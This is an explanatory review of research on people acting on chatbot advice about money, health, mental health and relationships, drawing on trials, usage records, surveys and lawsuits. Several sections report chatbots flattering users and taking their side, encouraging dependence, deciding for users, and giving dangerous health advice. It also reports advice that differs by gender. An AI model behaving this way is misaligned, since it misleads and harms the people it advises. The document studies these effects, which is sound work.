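Checking pension advice against real outcomes could take 40 years, so Taha Choukhmane and colleagues at MIT and Stanford used a simulation. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* describes their model of how people's incomes, jobs, investments and taxes change over a lifetime, which gave them a benchmark for good financial decisions. The researchers asked 1,000 adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing, and put these to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. They then calculated what would happen to people who followed the advice from age 22 to 89.

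The advice was better than the researchers had expected. The chatbots told people to save during their working lives, invest in diversified share funds and hold fewer shares after the age of 45. They did worse when circumstances changed. They told people who had lost a job to cut their spending too sharply, even when those people had saved for unemployment. They also let investments drift away from the intended mix. The advice improved when the researchers wrote more detailed requests.

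In the simulation, following the advice given to women also led to about $50,000, or 4%, less wealth at age 60 than following the advice given to men, a gap that no user could have noticed from their own conversation. About two thirds of the gap came from differences in what men and women wrote. The rest appeared when the researchers gave the chatbots the same request but labelled it as coming from a woman. For people who had not used AI for financial advice before, the shortfall was almost $100,000, or 6%.

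It is hard to say how much of the difference between the advice given to men and women is an error. Women live longer on average and face different risks to their income, so identical advice might not suit both. Choukhmane says there is no accepted framework for how advice should vary between groups. An economic model can calculate which plan leaves someone richer at 60, but not whether a person should accept less money to worry less during a market crash. The simulation also assumes that people follow the advice for decades, which few are likely to do.

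### Newer models and older ones

Chatbots have improved at some tasks whose answers users can't check. Nori and colleagues gave the same diagnostic cases and simple instructions to several models. GPT-4o got 49% right, and the newer o3 got 79%. Microsoft's 2026 results also improved largely because the underlying models did. A patient could not have checked these diagnoses, but the researchers knew the right ones, so the results don't show whether chatbots have also improved on questions whose answers nobody can check.

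Progress on such tasks can also be easy to miss. Suppose a research plan is useful only if it meets ten requirements, and plans from successive models meet three, six and nine of them. A scientist will reject all three plans and may conclude that AI isn't getting better at research. Scoring each requirement separately with a rubric would show steady improvement, provided that the experts can say what the requirements are.

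In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared chatbots' advice on well-being with the most upvoted advice on Reddit, in two studies with 210 participants in total. They ranked the chatbots higher overall and for effectiveness, warmth and willingness to seek advice from the same source again. The Reddit advice was a fairly demanding comparison because other users had already picked it out. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, which is some evidence that newer models do not always give better personal advice.

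GPT-5 may have become worse at giving advice as it became better at other things. Or the experts may have been partly rewarding a pleasant manner, which GPT-4o had more of. They judged how effective the advice seemed, but nobody followed it to see whether it worked. The second study suggests that manner mattered somewhat, because Reddit advice could compete with the chatbots' after the researchers lightly polished it. If polish sways experts when they compare advice for a study, it probably also sways the people who rate answers for training.

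## Trials in which people acted on a chatbot's advice

A chatbot that does well on written medical cases may be of little use to a patient who doesn't know which symptoms to mention. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to let people use it and see what they decide. Such trials can be unusually clear in medicine, because doctors can agree in advance on the right decision.

### Medical advice in conversation

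In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

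| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |
| Control group | Odds 1.76 times those of chatbot users | No detectable difference from chatbot users |

If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, that ratio implies that about 47% of the control group did. Using a chatbot therefore made people worse than the control group at working out what might be wrong, and no better at deciding what to do about it.

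The models did worse in conversation partly because people didn't tell them enough. They mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with more than 90% of cases when they received the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

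Participants also often left out relevant conditions that the chatbot had suggested. A relevant condition came up in about two thirds of conversations, but only about one third of final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

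The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues had a second language model play the patient, an approach that could save testers the cost of recruiting people. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. The simulations also did not show which scenarios real people would find hard to diagnose.

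The trial ran between August and October 2024, and current models may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were only acting as patients. A real patient feels the pain and has more reason to read the reply carefully, but may be too frightened to do so. The scenarios involved common conditions, which may have helped people who searched the web.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested whether more guidance improves these conversations. It was offered to 5,960 American adults on the Google Health App, and compared a chatbot given minimal instructions with two versions of an assistant that took people through set steps before a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient's health, and about equally safe. People who had structured conversations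 were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. This is encouraging, since leaving out information was one of the main problems in the earlier trial. But every group used a chatbot, and the survey came straight after the conversation, so the results don't show whether the appointments went better or whether a web search would have helped as much.

Studies commonly rely on what people say they feel or intend. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (2026), a review of the research, notes that studies of symptom checking relied largely on people's intentions and did not observe whether they followed the advice or sought care.

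### Personal advice from GPT-4o

For most personal problems, there is no doctors' list to compare a decision with. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute instead asked people what they had done and how they felt. The researchers had 2,302 UK residents talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most of them discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group discussed hobbies and interests with the same model. About 95% of participants returned for a second survey two to three weeks later.

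By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% had followed it. People followed high-stakes advice, such as advice that would be hard to reverse, about as often as low-stakes advice.

Luettgau and colleagues take this as a sign that people don't adjust their reliance to the stakes. That goes a little too far, because higher stakes are mainly a reason to check advice. Someone who sensibly asked a doctor or a friend before acting would still count as having followed the chatbot.

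The 75.6% is also self-reported. Some people may have misremembered, or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Most of the control group reported following advice from a chat about their hobbies, which gives some idea of how easily people say yes. The difference of 16 percentage points is more informative, because both groups had the same reasons to exaggerate. Even so, "following advice" could mean anything from taking a walk to leaving a job.

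Giving the model background information about users raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Commercial chatbots that store months of conversations have far more information about their users than this model had, so the effect might be larger in ordinary use.

Very little of the advice was harmful by professional standards. Clinicians, career coaches and counsellors helped train a language model to detect harmful advice, and the system replaced any message this model flagged before the participant saw it. The researchers then reviewed the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants, or about 1%, would have seen at least one. At that rate, a million unfiltered conversations like these would expose about 9,600 people to potentially harmful advice.

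The true figure could be higher, because the researchers could not count harmful messages that the filter missed. The filter also had only the user's account, so it could pass advice that was harmful because of something the user had left out.

The researchers detected no lasting effect of the advice on well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, and this difference had disappeared by the second survey. People who followed advice about a problem improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to carry out a plan are also more likely to feel better soon. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group developed notably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, so the advice doesn't seem to have harmed a minority while leaving the average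 unchanged.

Discussing a problem with GPT-4o did no more for well-being than discussing something else with it. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, these results can't show whether its advice was better than no advice or a friend's advice. Well-being in both groups returned to roughly its starting level, which suggests that neither conversation had a lasting benefit. But measures of general well-being can miss the benefits of advice. For example, someone could learn how to ask for a pay rise, get it, and still give the same answers to a questionnaire about depression.

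### Advice that takes the user's side

Advice that a counsellor would consider harmless can still encourage someone who is in the wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 descriptions of potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

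On average, the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This probably means 49 percentage points, because the human approval rate for the Reddit posts was 0% by design, and a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero. The models approved of 51% of the actions in those posts and 47% of the potentially harmful actions. For the general requests, human advisers approved 39% of the time, and the models' approval rate was about 48 points higher.

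The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total, comparing an AI reply that approved of the person's behaviour with one that disapproved. In the first two, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post whose author the community had blamed. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives in a live chat.

| Experiment | People | What else varied | Belief in being right, after approval | Willingness to repair the relationship, after approval |
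|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict | 804 | Warm or neutral tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict | 801 | Reply said to be from a human or an AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict | 800 | Nothing | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants who got a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault in 75% of cases when writing to the other person, compared with 50% of those who got an approving one. People still trusted the approving chatbot more, by 6% to 9% depending on the experiment and the kind of trust, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it.

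Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less and rate it lower, but didn't change how much its approval affected their judgment. A warm tone didn't affect their judgment. People seem to have responded to being told they were right, regardless of who said it or how.

These experiments show that approval and disapproval have different effects, but not how either compares with no advice. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the effect may therefore have come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. An additional experiment with 1,099 people in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this explanation. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to a sycophantic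 chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to a neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side. The two results don't directly conflict, because blaming someone is not quite the same as refusing to apologise.

In the experiment on real conflicts, nobody knew who had been in the wrong. If a participant had been treated badly, becoming more confident and less willing to apologise could have been an improvement.

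The comparison with humans also has a weakness, because the human responses came mostly from Reddit, where people like to argue. However, Cheng and colleagues found similar results using judgments from paid online workers. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison by having people discuss the same decision with either GPT-5.5 or another participant. The chatbot approved of what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. Both rarely challenged the person outright, so people may be less sycophantic than chatbots without being very critical, at least in polite conversations with strangers.

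Participants in that trial also had to decide in advance how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. They rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But they gave £25.80 on average after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences could easily be due to chance. The trial could have missed an effect of a few pounds. Still, people who say they trust an adviser may not act differently as a result.

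The chatbot may have had little effect because it adapted to the people it was advising. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that even sycophantic advice can pull people away from their first inclination. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decisions, such as how to invest, how much to share with a stranger and how to forecast the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or went straight to the decision. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Yet talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings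 0.22 standard deviations closer together. It also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart.

This is probably because people learn most from arguments they hadn't considered. The chatbot gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones, but someone who had already thought of the supporting arguments would learn only from the opposing ones. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be even more sycophantic, the effect shrank, but people still didn't move further towards their first choice than they would have without the chatbot.

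This is better evidence than Cheng and colleagues' experiments about how consulting a chatbot compares with not consulting one, because it includes people who had no conversation. It is weaker evidence about quarrels, because the chatbot could work out both sides of an investment decision from the task description, but in a quarrel it may know nothing that counts against the user. On questions of taste or value, moving away from a first inclination is not necessarily an improvement.

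### Chatbots built for mental health

The trials with the clearest benefits tested chatbots designed for a particular purpose. In a 2025 trial of 210 people, the therapy chatbot Therabot significantly reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety and the risk of eating disorders. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) calls this the most rigorous trial of its kind to date. It also warns that improvements from mental health chatbots tend not to last, citing work that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety after three months. That work dates from 2024, before the Therabot results came out, so it can't show whether Therabot's benefits faded.

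A trial of Flourish, a well-being app for students, found smaller benefits. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American institutions to either six weeks of access to the app or a waiting list. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, asks users how they feel and suggests activities such as keeping a journal, taking a walk or complimenting someone.

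By the end, students with the app reported more positive emotions than the control group, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their loneliness fell faster, and their sense of belonging grew. Depression, anxiety, stress and negative emotions did not measurably change, but these students weren't patients, and many would have had little room to improve.

Even these modest gains warrant caution. Most only just reached statistical significance. Students given a new app may report feeling better because they expect to, while those on a waiting list know they are missing out. Two of the researchers worked for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advised it and held shares, although researchers without these ties led recruitment and data collection.

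A trial of this kind can show that a chatbot helped people, without establishing whether each piece of advice was correct, if their symptoms improve more than those of a fair comparison group. Similarly, a trial can show that a drug works before anyone understands why. Developers of therapy chatbots therefore have a standard that they lack for advice about resigning or getting divorced. However, these trials don't show whether a general chatbot that nobody has tested in this way helps people.

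### Loneliness and dependence

Flourish encourages students to contact other people. Chatbots that act as companions themselves have been less effective against loneliness. Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another new student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot was no better than the journal. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Two new students who text each other might also meet in person, which isn't possible with a chatbot.

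*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a similar result from a three-week trial with 183 people. Daily chats with an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with playing word games.

People can become attached to a chatbot that does them no measurable good. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered a model to control how much it acted as if it wanted a relationship with the user, for example by expressing emotion or claiming to have experiences. Over four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday.

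In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had fallen to 4 points. Yet people with the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in future AI companionship. The researchers found that 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependence. They estimated that one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

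Seeking a relationship had no detectable effect on users' emotional or social health. People assigned to discuss emotional subjects ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss British politics. Like the comparison with hobbies in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, this suggests that the subject of the conversation matters less than people might hope. The emotional conversations themselves may not have been harmful, because people who had them ended up about as well as a separate group who talked to the chatbot only once.

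Repeated flattery may also change how people feel about their friends and families. In the longest of their studies, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 conversations over three weeks. At the end, people with the sycophantic version were almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask someone close to them. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), but spent no less time with other people.

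When the same researchers let 500 other people try all three versions, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people did not want a more sycophantic chatbot, but their standard chatbot already took the user's side, while Ibrahim and colleagues removed approving language from the neutral version. People may want roughly as much agreement as ordinary chatbots provide.

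People's preferences can shift toward AI even when the chatbot has no special instructions. In a trial run with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days (Shi, Fang and colleagues, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, 2026). Among those who discussed personal subjects, the preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3%, and the preference for talking to AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences changed little among those who discussed impersonal subjects. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which analyses what appears to be the same trial, concludes that preferences shifted even when people had not chosen AI support.

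A stronger preference for AI doesn't necessarily mean dependence, because some people may have learned that ChatGPT was better at this than they had expected. People also reported whom they would talk to, which may not match whom they did talk to.

The same trial's evidence on heavy use is harder to interpret. According to *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), the heaviest users ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes a day, so loneliness may have led to heavy use.

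### Choosing a good outcome

Each of these trials had to define success, and each definition would misjudge some advice:

| Trial | What counted as a good outcome | Advice it could misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Making the decision that doctors agreed on | Sensible advice on which doctors differ |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Greater well-being two to three weeks later | Advice to end an engagement, which may hurt for months before it helps |
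| Cheng and colleagues | Willingness to apologise and make amends | Advice to stay away from someone violent |
| Cachia and colleagues | More positive emotions and less loneliness | Comforting advice that leaves a debt unpaid |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Satisfaction with other people, and still turning to them for advice | Advice that helps someone see that their friends treat them badly |

Of these five trials, only the one by Bean and colleagues could measure overreliance, because it had a standard for marking answers wrong. For example, we can't tell which of the 75.6% who followed GPT-4o's personal advice were right to do so.

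The same chatbot can also do well on one measure and badly on another. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt better after talking to the sycophantic version, found it more helpful and were more inclined to act on its advice. A developer who measured success by users' ratings would release that version, even though it did worse on users' satisfaction with their friends and family.

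Researchers could reduce this problem by using several measures and by not relying only on the user's account. If the advice was about a quarrel, for example, they could ask the other person whether things had improved.

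## Usage records, surveys and case reports

In the trials, researchers decided who would talk to which chatbot, and often about what. In ordinary life people decide this for themselves, and some talk to a chatbot for hours during a crisis, which researchers could hardly arrange in a trial. The evidence about ordinary use comes from companies' records of conversations, surveys and reports of individual cases.

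### Handing decisions to Claude

For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from about a week on Claude's website in December 2025. They were looking for disempowerment, their term for when a conversation leaves someone with less accurate beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so they rated each conversation's potential to have these effects, from none to severe.

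Claude could distort users' beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion, their value judgments by ruling on who was right in a quarrel, and their actions by making decisions for them. Some users repeatedly asked what to text a romantic interest, and Claude wrote complete messages and said when to send them.

Severe ratings were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these daily. The rate of moderate or severe ratings of any kind was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, 5% for health and wellness, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

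These figures don't show that Claude's relationship advice is worse than its code. The ratings largely measure whether users hand over personal judgments to Claude, and requests to fix a program seldom involve any. The researchers also filtered out purely technical conversations before rating the rest. Someone who relied on unchecked code from Claude and unknowingly published an insecure login page would probably not be counted.

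When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with the user, and next most often by making precise claims about things nobody could know. It rarely made things up outright. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, and Claude had only the user's account to go on. Anthropic's own figures also showed a high rate of sycophancy on relationships. Users mostly asked for these judgments and rarely argued with them.

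Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. But when users had acted on Claude's words in ways that went against their values, for example by sending a message it had drafted, the share of thumbs up was well below average.

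That is roughly what the theory of feedback predicts, since people rated Claude lower once they had noticed a problem. But the result comes partly from how the researchers chose these cases, which they often identified by the user's expressions of regret. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less obliging reply.

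Training a chatbot directly on such ratings could make the problem worse. The researchers tested a model of the kind that scores answers during training, using 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over the user's judgment. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how often Claude did so. Training with this model might therefore neither worsen the problem nor correct it.

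The severity ratings are rough. Claude's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Among interactions that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the highest-risk fields. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different users had started leaving ratings.

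### What transcripts leave out

Only 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as minimums, because they could detect a case only if the user returned to the same conversation and mentioned what had happened.

Transcripts usually don't show how a chatbot's advice turned out. Suppose Claude tells a woman that her sister is manipulative and drafts a message cutting off contact, and the transcript ends there. It doesn't show whether she sent the message, softened it or deleted it. If she sent it, she is unlikely to return to the conversation a year later to say that she regrets it or that it was the right decision.

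Even a full record of what she did would not show what she would have done without Claude. She might have written something harsher herself, or asked a friend who had never liked the sister. Suppose 100 people send such a message after talking to a chatbot. If 70 would have cut off contact anyway, the chatbot changed 30 decisions. If all 100 would have, it changed none. The transcripts could look the same in both cases. Luettgau and colleagues at least had a control group that talked about hobbies, whereas a company's records contain only people who chose to ask.

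### Signs of distress on ChatGPT

The closest equivalent from OpenAI is a set of estimates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The newsletter Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on the 800 million who were then using ChatGPT each week:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
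| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes less explicit signs) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI also warns that small changes in measurement can greatly alter such low rates. In a hypothetical example, 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis. A detector finds 560 of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, or about 500 people. The measured rate is 0.106%, and nearly half of the people flagged are false alarms. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% instead, the measured rate rises to 0.156%, although the true rate is still 0.07%.

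The estimates don't show that ChatGPT causes distress. Many people have suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot, and some people who have such thoughts and do use one will mention them to it. Finding out whether ChatGPT makes matters worse would require comparing its users with similar people who don't use it. A count of users attached to ChatGPT also doesn't show whether they would otherwise have had friends to talk to or nobody.

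OpenAI also estimated that a model update had reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80% in such conversations. Mental health experts helped write and check the guidelines, although clinicians judging individual replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI did not report what happened to the people who received the replies.

### Surveys of health advice

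Surveys can cover what people did after a conversation ended. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 34% had used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of adults had used them to try to find out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% for help deciding whether to see a doctor.

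Among these users, 47% found the information very or extremely helpful, 48% found it somewhat helpful, and 5% were dissatisfied. These ratings are weak evidence that the information was right, because participants in Shekar and colleagues' experiments rated inaccurate medical answers about as highly as doctors' answers.

For most people, chatbots are one source among several. In an earlier Pew survey, from October 2025, 85% of adults got health information at least sometimes from professionals and 22% from chatbots, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*.

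In a poll by KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, 58% of people who had used AI for advice about physical health in the past year had followed up with a doctor or other provider. Of those who had used it for mental health, only 42% had followed up with a mental health professional, though that group had 234 people, so the figure could be off by 8 points.

The rest did not necessarily act on unchecked advice. Someone who asked about a cold and stayed at home probably did the right thing, and others may have ignored the chatbot. The poll also counted people who followed up later, which could mean the next day or after it was too late to help.

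The 47-country survey covered unchecked answers more directly. Its fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, so it reflects attitudes to much older systems than today's. According to The New Times, 66% said they relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Colleagues or customers will often point out mistakes at work, so a survey about personal advice might find fewer admitted mistakes simply because fewer people discover them.

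### Why people use what they don't trust

In the 47-country survey, 66% of people used AI regularly and 46% were willing to trust it, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The gap may be partly because the question about trust concerned AI systems in general, while people use a particular chatbot for a particular purpose, and may ask it only about things that hardly matter.

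People's reasons for asking a chatbot also often have little to do with its reliability. In the KFF poll, 65% of those who had used AI for health said a major reason was wanting a quick answer. Only 18% said a major reason was that the information was as reliable as a provider's. Patients may consider a chatbot worse than a doctor and still use it because no doctor is available at that hour.

People sometimes report less trust than they show in practice, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, and sometimes more, as in the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues.

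Users express more trust than non-users. In the KFF poll, 69% of those who had used AI for physical health trusted it at least a fair amount for health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. People who already trust AI may be more willing to try it, or using it may build trust. The second would be more worrying, since most users get little feedback on whether their trust is deserved, but a single poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

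Frequent users are also more confident in their own judgment. In a second poll by KFF (2026), 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly believed they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot, compared with 51% of those who used it less often or never. The experiments give little reason to expect that frequent users have become better at this, though they may have. Steyvers and colleagues' participants did only slightly better than guessing when they judged answers by the chatbot's explanation.

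It matters who runs a survey. Pew and KFF are non-profit organisations that publish their methods and try to represent the whole adult population. Academics led the 47-country survey but worked with KPMG, which advises companies on AI. Surveys by companies such as Uswitch, a British price-comparison site, call for more caution. Uswitch earns money when people choose products through its site, so it has a commercial interest in whether they ask a chatbot instead. Such a company's figures could be accurate, but readers need to know the exact question and how the company recruited respondents before relying on them.

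### When people can't reach a professional

Some people ask a chatbot about their health because they can't see a doctor. In KFF's March poll, a third of US adults had used AI for health. Of these, 19% said a major reason was that they couldn't afford to see a provider, and 18% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Each reason therefore applied to about 6% of all US adults.

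| Users of AI for health | Cost was a major reason | Lack of a provider or appointment was a major reason |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19% | 18% |
| Under 30 | 29% | 38% |
| 50 and over | 12% | 6% |
| Household income below $40,000 | 32% | 25% |

Uninsured adults were also about twice as likely as insured adults to have used AI for mental health advice (30% compared with 14%). Younger people tend to have lower incomes and are less likely to be insured, so these groups overlap.

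Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, so chatbots may not mainly serve people who lack medical care. But lower-income users are more likely than upper-income users to turn to chatbots because they can't get care. A rule that made chatbots refuse medical questions would inconvenience richer users and might leave poorer users with nobody to ask.

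For someone in the second group, the alternatives to a chatbot may be a web search, a relative or waiting to see what happens, so a good doctor is the wrong comparison. A moderately reliable chatbot is more valuable to someone with these alternatives, but it isn't guaranteed to help. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people who relied mostly on web searches and their own knowledge did better than chatbot users at naming a relevant condition.

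A person without a doctor is also less likely to find out that a chatbot's answer was bad. The chatbot can tell them that a symptom is worth paying for a visit, which could be its most useful advice, or wrongly reassure them that it isn't. KFF did not ask what happened to their health, so its polls measure how many people are in this position but not whether chatbots leave them better off.

### A case of bromide poisoning

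In the best-known published case of harm from a chatbot's health advice, a 60-year-old man had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Audrey Eichenberger, Stephen Thielke and Adam Van Buskirk described the case in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* in 2025.

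Bromide is poisonous when it builds up in the body. The man came to a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He became increasingly paranoid, hallucinated and tried to leave, and the hospital held him for psychiatric treatment. Blood tests eventually showed a bromide level of 1,700 milligrams per litre, compared with a normal maximum of about 7. He recovered and went home after three weeks.

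The blood test leaves little doubt that bromide had poisoned him, but the evidence about ChatGPT is weaker because the doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. The man may have received a similar answer, which would make sense for a cleaning product but not for food.

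The man could have checked this answer, because medical textbooks have described bromide poisoning for generations. He got feedback in the form of symptoms, but the poison also made him paranoid, and he blamed the neighbour.

### Lawsuits over suicide and delusion

Most of the other prominent cases are lawsuits, and a complaint contains claims that the plaintiff has yet to prove. One of the earliest was Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son (Fortune, 2025). The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided who was at fault.

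In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT coached him. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, saying that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that dated from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The two accounts may be compatible, because a chatbot could recommend help many times and still make things worse at other times.

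Another pair of lawsuits concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal case is about whether it contributed to his suicide. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal case while the state case continued. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

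Some lawsuits are about medical advice. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures, and that this contributed to her death. No court has tested the claim, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

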